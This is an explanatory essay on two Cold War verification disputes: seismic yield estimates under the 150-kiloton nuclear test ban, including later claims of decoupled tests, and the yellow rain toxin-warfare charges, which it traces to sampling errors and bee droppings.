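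where mb is the P-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. He took the bias relative to Nevada to be about 0.35 units of magnitude, so waves from Kazakhstan were a little over twice as large. A true 150-kiloton test there produces a magnitude of about 6.20. An analyst who ignored the bias would use a first constant lower by 0.35 and would calculate

log Y = (6.196 − 4.133) / 0.787 ≈ 2.62, so Y ≈ 418 kilotons

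| Correction applied | Reading for a true 150-kiloton test | True yield that reads as 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 418 | 54 |
| Half (0.175) | 250 | 90 |
| Full (0.35) | 150 | 150 |

With half the correction, any Soviet test above about 90 kilotons would have looked like a violation. The official estimates used different constants, and published formulas vary too. The Nevada curve used in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) would convert a magnitude of 6.2 to a yield of 600 to 700 kilotons. In all these formulas, though, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield.

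### What a "factor of two" meant

Even with the right bias correction, yield estimates vary. Rock structures near the explosion and under each station strengthen or weaken the seismic waves, and some explosions pass more of their energy into the surrounding rock than others. When the two countries signed the treaty in 1974, American officials put the uncertainty of their estimates at a "factor of two", meaning that for a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calculated that half would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons.

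The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough. They reasoned that a Soviet programme of testing above the limit would show up over time, and that a single undetected test would bring little military benefit.

A reading above 150 kilotons was not alone a sign of cheating. If a country tests at exactly the limit, about half of its tests will read above it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 20 explosions at exactly 150 kilotons had a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 or more. It compared the problem to police radar, where an officer does not ticket a driver whose speed reads 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. It suggested that, by a similar standard, a reading would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before a violation became likely.

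Random error shrinks when analysts combine independent measurements. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n)

Seismologists could estimate a test's yield by more than one method, because an explosion produces several kinds of seismic waves, including waves that travel along the Earth's surface and "Lg" waves, which stay trapped in the crust. Combining methods reduces the uncertainty if their errors are independent. Two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. For the Nevada site, Pentagon researchers combined three methods with uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 and reached 1.33. The US government nevertheless continued to quote a factor of two for Soviet tests.

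Averaging does not remove systematic error. Suppose the Soviet Union conducts 16 tests of exactly 150 kilotons, American analysts apply half the proper correction, and each reading has a random uncertainty factor of two. Averaging the 16 readings cuts the random factor to about 1.19, but the average settles around 250 kilotons, with a 95% range of roughly 210 to 297. Further tests at the same site would make the analysts more confident in this wrong answer, because the same faulty correction goes into every estimate. The remedy is calibration, which here means recording an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield is known by other means.

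In early 1987 Robert Barker, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, gave two Senate committees a misleading account of the uncertainty in US yield estimates. He said that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have released as much as 300, or as little as 75. The 95% applied to the whole range from 75 to 300, but senators could easily have concluded that such a test had probably been twice the limit. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more.

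The Office of Technology Assessment multiplied these odds to estimate that two 300-kiloton tests would both escape notice about once in 1,600 attempts, and three about once in 64,000. These figures were too reassuring, because odds can be multiplied this way only when the errors are independent. By the office's own account, most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests came from the bias correction, which was common to all tests at a site. If the Americans had corrected too much, they would have underestimated every Soviet test there. A Soviet planner could have exploited that mistake only by knowing about it, and the Americans had in fact corrected too little, which made their estimates too high.

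### The correction of 1977

The US Air Force ran the seismic network that monitored foreign nuclear tests. Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

In 1977 the Air Force centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel then recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data indicated, because it wanted to be fairly sure it would not underestimate any Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh say the official correction was 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40, and they complain that the government never gave its reasons.

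The panel accepted more false alarms to miss fewer violations. That can be a reasonable policy choice, but the panel built it into a technical constant. An official who later received a yield in kilotons could easily have mistaken it for the seismologists' best estimate.

Over the next decade, several panels of seismologists recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it more than once. The government kept its "likely violation" finding despite these changes and the even split among US agencies in 1987. In June 1988, William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the evidence for the finding had become stronger. Asked for his reasoning, he said that the United States wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were violating the treaty,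 he said. This reasoning put the burden of proof on the Soviet Union and treated the limits of American monitoring as evidence of Soviet cheating.

The data exchange awaiting ratification was a partial remedy because it included the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area. But senators hesitated to ratify partly because they doubted the United States could measure Soviet yields, so the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988. The Soviet Union could also have supplied false yields. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviet Union was complying, but it acknowledged that many experts saw little value in figures nobody could check.

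### Had Soviet yields doubled?

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Soviet Union had violated the limit. It claimed that Carter's White House had introduced the correction to avoid a confrontation, immediately making tests that had looked like 300 kilotons legal. Carter did have a motive, since he was seeking a complete ban on nuclear testing and a Soviet violation would have made one harder to win support for. But although the correction was politically convenient, the geology justified an even larger one.

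The foundation had a better argument that did not depend on the size of the correction. Waves from explosions at the same site pass through much the same rock, so analysts can compare the explosions even if they do not know the bias. After 1978, Soviet tests at the Shagan River area of the Kazakh site appeared about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been near 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. The later tests could have been legal only if the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which the foundation thought incredible given the Soviet record on other treaties.

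The largest magnitudes did rise, from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2, according to Evernden and Marsh. But under Sykes's formula, those magnitudes correspond to roughly 50 and 150 kilotons. The explanation the foundation dismissed was apparently right. Sykes found that after July 1973 the Soviet Union did not test above 120 kilotons at Shagan River until June 1979.

The reason Soviet testers stayed so far below the limit is less clear. One suggestion is that they later moved their high-yield tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island site. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that yields at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Neither point establishes a motive, but the foundation's argument depended on the Soviet Union always testing as close to the limit as it could.

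The foundation also counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared substantially above the limit. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because all 15 estimates used the same correction.

Seismologists could check the correction in several ways that did not rely on the size of P waves, most directly by using surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, Sykes and Cifuentes (1984) used surface waves to recalculate the yields of Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982. The seven largest tests had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. Surface waves can give inaccurate yield estimates when an explosion releases stress already stored in the rock, so the calibration used only tests where this effect was small.

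Evernden and Marsh describe further checks. P waves travel more slowly through hot rock, and comparing arrival times indicated a bias of about 0.45, while the mix of frequencies in the waves indicated one of about 0.35.

They also compared seismic estimates with the yields of Soviet warheads, which the CIA had judged from other evidence to be between 300 and 600 kilotons. Five large explosions on Novaya Zemlya before the treaty were probably tests of such warheads. The official correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for these explosions, but no Soviet warhead of that size was known. A correction of 0.35 to 0.40 gave 300 to 500 kilotons. This argument assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full yield, but its agreement with the seismic evidence is impressive, because a mistake about warheads and a mistake about wave speeds would be unlikely to match.

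Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought the likely explanation was small errors in the formula or unusual rock, and argued that a Soviet designer would gain nothing by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. A sceptic could fairly reply that they looked for an innocent explanation only after their numbers came out above the limit. Their result was still far below the 300 kilotons that the Heritage Foundation alleged.

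The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same method to both countries' tests. It put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 above 150 kilotons, and about the same number of American tests. The Soviet estimates were within the scatter that seismologists would expect from a country observing the limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main American centres of nuclear weapons design, had reached the same conclusion in its own statistical studies. Its conclusion deserves extra weight because a weapons laboratory had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union and making tighter limits on testing more likely.

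### CORRTEX and the Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with measurements at the test site. It preferred a technique called CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

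Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. CORRTEX also infers the yield from the movement of rock and depends on experience with similar rock, although the administration described it as a direct measurement. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite. Data from a broad span of time averaged 110 kilotons, while data from a narrower span, which analysts knew to choose because of earlier tests, averaged 60. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change a reading near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

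The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could match CORRTEX once the Soviet site was calibrated. It considered CORRTEX a good way to do the calibration, after which foreign teams would no longer need to attend every large test. CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because it requires a cable in a hole next to an announced explosion.

Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear policy, wrote in 1988 that colleagues hoping to prevent a complete test ban regarded the technique's limitations as virtues, since working on ways to measure legal tests took time away from banning them. Cochran's *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990) cites this as strong evidence that the demand for on-site measurement was a delaying tactic. Cochran, the environmentalist who had visited Krasnoyarsk, was campaigning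 for further limits on testing. Gaffney's article is good evidence of what some officials wanted, but it cannot show whether their estimates of Soviet yields were wrong.

The two governments tried out the methods together in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a device of 100 to 150 kilotons and let the other measure it on site. The Soviet test took place at Shagan River on 14 September. The New York Times reported that the Americans measured 115 kilotons on site and the Soviets 122. With only half the proper correction, Sykes's formula would have put a test of that size at about 200 kilotons, making a test that both countries had measured as below the limit look like a clear violation.

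A few weeks earlier, CORRTEX had measured the American test in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, according to the Washington Post. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said it was clearly below the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under a headline about an American "violation", but added that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured the explosion at 140 kilotons.

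Robinson was probably right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125 kilotons. But American officials were now excusing a reading above the limit as ordinary measurement error, as seismologists had done for years with Soviet tests. The Americans knew the size of their own device but not of Soviet ones. That was a good reason to want calibration, but not to treat high Soviet readings as probable violations.

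The official measurements remained secret. Cochran said that the Soviet Union did not object to publishing them and that the US government's refusal to do so was hampering independent research. A lawsuit to obtain the measurements failed, so the public figures for both tests come from newspapers.

### What Sykes could and could not exclude

In its February 1990 report to Congress, the George H. W. Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. This wording left open whether the tests had actually exceeded it or the evidence was flawed. In September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with a new protocol that allowed both seismic and on-site measurements.

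Soviet scientists had published the yields of some of their tests from before 1973. To check these figures, Sykes fitted a formula to explosions of known yield elsewhere in the world and adjusted it for the rock at Shagan River, leaving out the new Soviet data. His estimates closely matched the Soviet figures, and adding those figures to the data barely changed the formula. For a test in November 1972, the Soviet figure was 165 kilotons and his estimate was 154. For one in December, the figures were 140 and 138. Soviet scientists would have found it hard to invent yields that agreed so well with measurements from foreign stations.

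He also found that P-wave strength differed between the south-western and north-eastern parts of the site, which earlier analysts had assumed was more uniform, so he corrected for each area separately. Averaging P-wave and Lg estimates reduced the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.14, though the formula could still be off by a factor of up to 1.2.

Only five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 came out above the limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. Sykes considered all five consistent with compliance. Many others clustered around 138 kilotons, as one would expect if weapons designers were working just below the limit. American tests showed a similar cluster.

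The method could not rule out a violation of up to 10%, or about 15 kilotons, and the treaty tolerated an occasional slight breach. The most likely violations were the tests of 18 August 1979 and 27 October 1984, with estimated yields of 169 and 170 kilotons. A test above about 190 kilotons would have stood out. On a strict legal reading, the question of compliance could still be open, but the estimates contradicted the claim that the Soviet Union had been testing at twice the limit.

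Many of the people who defended the Soviet record had worked together, so their publications are not fully independent. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Sykes had sat on its advisory panel. However, Livermore's studies, the on-site measurements and the published Soviet yields all support the case for compliance, so it does not depend on the defenders' authority.

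### Charges of very small tests since 2019

The United States has since accused Russia and China of nuclear tests at least thousands of times smaller than the old 150-kiloton limit. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force, but all three countries say they are observing a moratorium on testing. The United States interprets the treaty as setting a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out even an experiment with a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction.

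In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard for nuclear testing. The State Department repeated the charge in 2020 and raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had muffled them to escape detection. China denied the accusation.

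The organisation that runs the treaty's global monitoring network replied that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. It later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that the data were insufficient to identify the cause. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These findings do not support the American charge, but they do not rule out a much smaller or well-muffled test. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, Rombach and Wirth's analysis for a German foreign policy institute, treats the charge as unconfirmed.

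The muffling technique, known as decoupling, is to explode a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. Sykes estimated that a one-kiloton explosion in parts of the Soviet Union would have a magnitude of 4.46 if packed tightly in salt, but only 2.61 in a large enough cavity. If his formula for salt held at such small sizes, a tightly packed explosion of about five tonnes would also have a magnitude of 2.61. An analyst who measures that magnitude has to decide whether the explosion was muffled, and the answer changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 200. The correction disputed in the 1970s changed yield estimates by a factor of less than three.

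On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve American detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the charge against China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The experiment should help analysts recognise a muffled explosion, but they will still have to adjust the results for the rock and cavities at a Chinese site they have not calibrated.

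## Yellow rain and the charge of toxin warfare

The United States charged that the Soviet Union had supplied toxin weapons for wars in Southeast Asia, and it has never withdrawn the charge. The evidence was much weaker than in the dispute over nuclear tests, where both governments had long seismic records and argued about how to interpret them. The toxin evidence came from refugees in camps, spots on leaves and a handful of laboratory tests near the limit of what chemists could detect. No Western observer saw an attack. Most of the evidence failed when other people checked it, and the yellow material that refugees handed over as poison turned out to be the droppings of wild honeybees.

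### The announcement in Berlin

The reports came from people on the losing side of two wars. In Laos, the CIA had recruited an army among the Hmong, a highland people, to fight the communists. After the communists won in 1975, Lao and Vietnamese forces attacked Hmong villages, and tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. In Cambodia, Khmer Rouge soldiers were fighting the Vietnamese army that had invaded in December 1978. The refugees and soldiers described aircraft, rockets and shells releasing coloured smoke, powder or liquid, most often yellow, after which people vomited, bled and died. By the end of 1981, these accounts covered 260 incidents and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 incidents and 981 deaths in Cambodia (Tucker, 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*).

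The Carter administration protested to the Soviet, Lao and Vietnamese governments in 1979, and all three denied the reports. Army chemists found no known chemical weapon in the samples that refugees brought out. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, suggested that the poison might be trichothecenes, toxins that moulds produce on grain. These toxins can blister the skin and cause vomiting and internal bleeding, much as some refugees had described. Soviet scientists had studied them after mouldy bread killed thousands of people in 1944. The most important one in this dispute is T-2.

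Army medical intelligence arranged for Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, to test a sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia. He reported finding three trichothecenes. On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of three poisons "not indigenous to the region". If the Soviet Union had supplied them, it had broken both the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention.

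Haig had only that one test, which no other laboratory had confirmed. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) uses declassified documents to trace the leaf sample. A Thai army officer had given it to an American embassy official in March 1981. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water and passing through a strange, perfume-like smell. They had seen no spraying aircraft or chemical shells. Henry Wilde, the State Department's regional medical officer, went into Cambodia, examined patients and attributed their illness to chronic malaria or other natural disease, and possibly to battle fatigue. A note sent with the leaves recorded mould growing on them, which should have raised the possibility that the poison was natural.

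Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result without further tests. On 3 September Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, advised Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment, so as not to spoil the plan for "securing the maximum impact from this issue". These memoranda show officials planning an announcement before they knew whether the result was right, but they do not suggest that anyone invented the evidence.

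In March 1982, Haig (1982) told Congress in *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* that Lao and Vietnamese forces under Soviet supervision had used lethal chemical and toxin weapons in Laos since 1975. He made similar charges against Vietnamese forces in Cambodia and Soviet forces in Afghanistan. He wrote that the first sample came from a village where people had died after an attack, and that every relevant agency agreed with his conclusions "without qualification". In November, his successor, George Shultz (1982), repeated the charges in an update to the report. Both men relied mainly on refugee testimony, yellow samples and laboratory reports of trichothecenes.

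### The interviews

Hundreds of witnesses could have provided strong evidence if interviewers had questioned them well. Colonel Charles Lewis, who led an Army medical team to the Thai camps in October 1979, told Congress that his team had tried to interview only people who had witnessed or suffered attacks. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, explain that the team's Hmong interpreters chose these people, so the interviewers never met anyone from the same villages who would have denied an attack. The second question on the team's form was "Where were you when it happened?", which assumed that something had happened. Tucker adds that former officers of the Hmong army ran the two camps from which nearly all the Laotian accounts came. Refugees who hoped for asylum in the West also had a reason to tell American officials what the officials seemed to want to hear.

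Haig had reported a common set of symptoms that pointed to trichothecenes: skin irritation, dizziness, nausea, and bloody vomiting and diarrhoea. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin reviewed 217 interviews from 1979 to 1983, 193 of them with Hmong refugees, and found only five people who described the whole set. That alone is not decisive, because a real poison would not affect everyone alike. But only 8% mentioned bloody vomiting, 10% bloody diarrhoea, and 21% rashes or blisters. Malaria, dysentery or a bombing raid could also cause the more common complaints.

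The American embassy in Bangkok also had doubts about the interviews and asked Washington for a proper investigation. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments worked in Thailand from November 1983 to October 1986. It consisted of an Army chemical officer, a military doctor and a diplomat, with a secretary and interpreters for Hmong and Khmer. The team re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same places.

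Many of the accounts proved unreliable when the team checked them. One man who had said he saw attacks on a village and six deaths "with his own eyes" now explained that he had been fighting in distant jungle and had heard about them from others. A woman whom a British nurse had recorded as a victim denied ever experiencing an attack. Another man described gassing when he was in a group but denied it when the interviewer took him aside. The team also found a resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain around which Haig and Shultz had placed most of the Laotian attacks. He had never seen an attack or any sign of one.

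The team also found that three families whose houses had stood ten metres apart could not agree to within four months on when an attack had happened. The team explained that the Hmong reckoned time by seasons. Yet many interview records from 1979 gave exact days, and Haig had written that intelligence showed military activity at "the time and place of every incident" involving lethal agents. If interviewers or interpreters had helped to supply the dates, this match was much weaker evidence.

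Between December 1983 and June 1984 the team investigated 36 suspected new attacks and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. Its doctors diagnosed smoke inhalation, blast injuries, heat stress and battle fatigue. Watson's agency replied that the attacks had largely stopped by 1983, so the team had come too late. That could explain why the team confirmed no new attacks, but not why earlier witnesses changed their stories.

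Haig had also relied on a Lao pilot who defected and said he had fired rockets. The pilot "surmised" that their smoke was poison. A US Air Force pilot questioned the defector again and concluded that the rockets very probably contained no poison and may have scattered small metal darts. The embassy sent this conclusion to Washington in January 1981, more than a year before Haig's report to Congress. Merle Pribbenow, a CIA officer in the region from 1981 to 1983, later wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese prisoners and defectors, none of whom knew of anything like yellow rain. Rockets came up in more than half of the 60 interviews Haig summarised, but nobody ever recovered a chemical rocket, shell or bomb.

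### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British government's chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had been testing such samples since 1979 without identifying their main ingredient. Scientists in Australia, Canada, Thailand, France, Sweden and the US Army soon found pollen too. Meselson and Robinson count at least 100 yellow samples from alleged attacks that were examined under a microscope, and all of them were mainly pollen.

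American officials decided that the pollen was part of the weapon. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson suggested that the poison first entered through the skin and that, once the liquid dried, people inhaled toxic dust whose pollen grains were the right size to stay in the lungs. She called it a "clever mixture". Kenneth Adelman, then the deputy American representative at the United Nations, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the pollen was commercially produced.

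If Watson was right, the material should have been fairly uniform and should have dispersed easily when dry. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on the same leaf. The dried spots also did not disperse easily. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and the grains were hollow, as though something had digested their contents.

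Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, helped organise a workshop on the evidence in April 1983. As it ended, participants telephoned Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, who recognised their description of yellow rain as bee droppings. Honeybees digest the inside of a pollen grain and excrete the shell. *Origin of Yellow Rain* (Ashton, Meselson and colleagues, 1983) reported that droppings from one Asian honeybee species averaged 3.3 millimetres across, while spots from an alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2 millimetres.

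Nobody at the workshop knew whether Asian bees produced enough droppings at once for people to mistake them for a spray. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul saw such a shower near Chiang Mai. Great numbers of bees left their nests, flying too high to be seen easily, and for several minutes dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The following month the State-Defense team went with Akratanakul to look for showers, and one fell on the team's doctor and its Hmong interpreter.

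Chinese scientists had solved the same puzzle several years earlier. In 1976 villagers in Jiangsu province reported showers that they called "yellow rain", and some feared that aircraft were dropping poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found no illness, saw pollen from local plants under the microscope and concluded that the showers were bee droppings. They published this in 1977, but Western investigators learned of it only in 1983. A 1989 study, described in Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018), offered a reason for the bees' defecation flights. The bees lost a fifth of their weight on them, which helps to keep the nest from overheating on hot days.

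Bees also defecated outside rebel villages, though defenders of the charge had asked why they would do so only there. In February 1982 spots appeared in the Thai village of Ban Sa Tong, where villagers had seen a high-flying aircraft but nobody fell ill. In a letter to Scientific American (1986), Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and Guillemin mentioned two other possible cases. Thai villagers had recently blamed yellow showers on imaginary Burmese atom bomb tests, and in 1964 Cambodia had complained to the United Nations that American and South Vietnamese aircraft were spraying villages with lethal yellow powder. People under attack from the air had good reason to suspect that a yellow shower was poisonous, and officials in the Thai camps were collecting such reports.

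Bee droppings account for the yellow material, but not for the illnesses, the smaller number of reports of red, white or green smoke, or the reports from Afghanistan, where scientists know of no showers of bee droppings. Still, the discovery weakened the testimony as well as the evidence from the samples. If aircraft had also dropped lethal quantities of another substance, it is hard to explain why witnesses who brought out dozens of samples of bee droppings failed to notice or collect it.

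### The laboratory tests

Tests for a few parts per million of a compound in blood or pollen can easily give false positives, because other substances can look similar in the instruments and traces from earlier work can linger on glassware. Control samples, from comparable places or people that nobody claims were exposed, show whether the compound turns up anyway. Blanks are artificial samples known to be free of the compound. Running one before and after each real sample can reveal contamination inside the laboratory. A second laboratory can catch errors specific to the first if both test parts of the same sample.

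| Laboratory | Trichothecenes in samples from alleged attacks |
|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | Found in 5 environmental samples and in about 20 people |
| Rutgers University | Found in 1 yellow powder and in tissue from an autopsy |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | None in 251 environmental samples |
| Porton Down (Britain) | None in about 50 environmental and 20 blood, urine or other human samples |
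| Swedish defence laboratory | None in about 50 samples |
| French defence laboratory | None in any sample |

The Army, British and French laboratories were run by governments that had accused the Soviet Union or endorsed the accusation, so they had no obvious motive to miss the poison. The laboratories disagreed most clearly about a yellow powder called C-168-81, which had supposedly fallen from a twin-engined aircraft near Phu Bia on 13 March 1981. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of T-2, its highest result for any sample from an alleged attack, and 27 parts per million of a second trichothecene. The Army laboratory and Porton each tested a portion and found neither poison, though their methods should have detected even a few parts per million.

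Even the Minnesota figure was low for a weapon. Tucker gives the lethal dose of T-2 by mouth as about 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man. At 143 milligrams per kilogram of powder, he would have to swallow

35 / 143 ≈ 0.24 kilograms

or about a quarter of a kilogram of it. A smaller dose might kill through the lungs, and the powder might once have been stronger. But T-2 would still have been an odd choice for an army. When inhaled it is roughly a hundred times less lethal than the nerve agent sarin, according to the review *Military Importance of Natural Toxins and Their Analogs*.

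Defenders of the charge argued that the poison had decayed before the government laboratories tested for it. They had some experimental support from P. J. Hannan of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who found that trichothecenes react with vegetation and disappear from the leaf surface in less than a week. But such rapid loss also makes Minnesota's results harder to explain, because its first positive leaf sample was about four months old. C-168-81 was a powder and may have behaved differently, but its T-2 would still have had to last seven months until the Minnesota test and then almost vanish over roughly the next year. Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment showing such decay under the laboratories' storage conditions.

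In blood, decay counts strongly against the charge. Most of the blood samples with intact T-2 came from people who said the attack had happened between one and ten weeks earlier. Ashton and colleagues cite animal studies suggesting that the amount of T-2 in blood halves every few hours. If it halved every six hours, one week would contain 28 halvings, leaving

1 / 2²⁸ ≈ 1 / 270,000,000

of the original amount. Any T-2 in the blood therefore almost certainly came from something more recent, such as mouldy food or the laboratory itself.

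The autopsy was the defenders' best chemical evidence, because researchers at Minnesota and Rutgers both reported high levels of trichothecenes in the dead man's tissue. But he died five weeks after the alleged attack, and T-2, one of the trichothecenes, was most concentrated in his stomach and intestines, alongside another mould toxin. Defenders suggested that he had inhaled particles and then swallowed them, but contaminated food eaten in his last day or two fits the timing better.

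The Rutgers powder shows why investigators need a chain of custody, the record of who held a sample from collection to analysis. A Hmong soldier had reportedly scraped the powder off vegetation in Laos and given it to an American in a refugee camp, who gave it to ABC News. The network passed it to a private laboratory, which moved it to new vials and sent it to Joseph Rosen at Rutgers. Rosen also found signs of polyethylene glycol, a synthetic compound, and argued that this ruled out a natural origin. But manufacturers use the compound in paper, lubricants and detergents, so it could have entered the sample at any stage, and nobody had the records to show whether it did.

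Mirocha's Minnesota laboratory was also a risky place to look for traces of T-2, because it had published more than 20 papers in the previous four years on work with substantial amounts of trichothecenes. The Army and Porton found that they needed new glassware for every test to avoid contamination. No one has proved that contamination occurred at Minnesota, and Mirocha told Hillmer and Yang that he was confident "we found what we said we found" (*Ignorance as Bias*, 2017).

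The poisons did occur naturally in the region, contrary to Haig's claim. Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 out of 270 people in Thailand who had not claimed exposure, and Porton later found them in Thai food crops. In 1983 the critics thought mouldy food probably explained the positive tests. As negative results accumulated, they leaned towards laboratory error, because other laboratories should also have detected a poison that was common in food or on leaves.

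### The disputed control samples

American officials said that their control samples were clean. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War* argued that this made natural poisoning highly unlikely, but there were too few samples to support that conclusion. Among the environmental samples that Ashton and colleagues reviewed, 6 from alleged attack sites were positive and 57 were negative, while all 16 controls were negative. If the poison had been equally common in both groups, there would still have been about a one in four chance that all six positives came from the alleged attack sites. At least nine of the controls also came from a different season. The human controls were apparently healthy and had not necessarily eaten the same food as the alleged victims.

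A later internal report did more damage to the charge. In April 1987 an analyst at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, where Watson had worked on the case, tabulated Minnesota's results for 146 people listed as controls. Of these, 24 (16%) had tested positive. Nobody claimed that the controls had been attacked, so a positive result could not show that anyone else had been. The analyst concluded that the blood and urine samples "cannot be used as evidence" of toxin warfare.

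Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, report nearly the opposite result, with 26 of 146 alleged victims testing positive and every control testing negative. The figure of 146 appears in both accounts, so someone may have confused the two groups, but neither publication resolves the conflict. The 1987 report deserves considerable weight because its author worked for the agency that had proposed the toxin theory. Meselson and Robinson still treat its figures with caution and call for an audit of the original records. Katz and Singer note that the samples no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the tests.

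### The case for the charge

In February 1982 the American intelligence agencies conceded in a joint estimate, the CIA's *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1982), that their evidence on the Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense". They still found the case "thoroughly convincing" because refugee accounts, samples, defectors and secret intelligence seemed to support the same conclusion. Such reasoning works well when the pieces of evidence are independent, as they largely were at Krasnoyarsk. But here the refugees had drawn attention to the yellow material, described the symptoms that suggested trichothecenes, and supplied the dates that analysts compared with intelligence. Bad interviews could therefore have distorted nearly all the other evidence.

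Katz and Singer defend the match between refugee reports and military operations, finding that more than 60% of the reports between 1979 and 1982 were consistent with other intelligence, including known battles and flight paths. But Lao and Vietnamese forces were attacking the Hmong so often that many mistaken reports would also have coincided with military activity. It is hard to say whether 60% is high without a control showing how often an arbitrary date and place would match.

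Refugees described harm to people, animals and plants, and H. Bruno Schiefer, a veterinary pathologist in Canada, knew of no disease in Southeast Asia that affected all three. He accepted that the reports might reflect some exaggeration, hearsay and political pressure, but thought it "highly unlikely" that imagination or propaganda explained the essentials of all of them. But a single disease need not explain all the harm. People and animals in a war zone suffer from hunger, infection, explosives, phosphorus and smoke, and witnesses may have combined separate misfortunes into one story.

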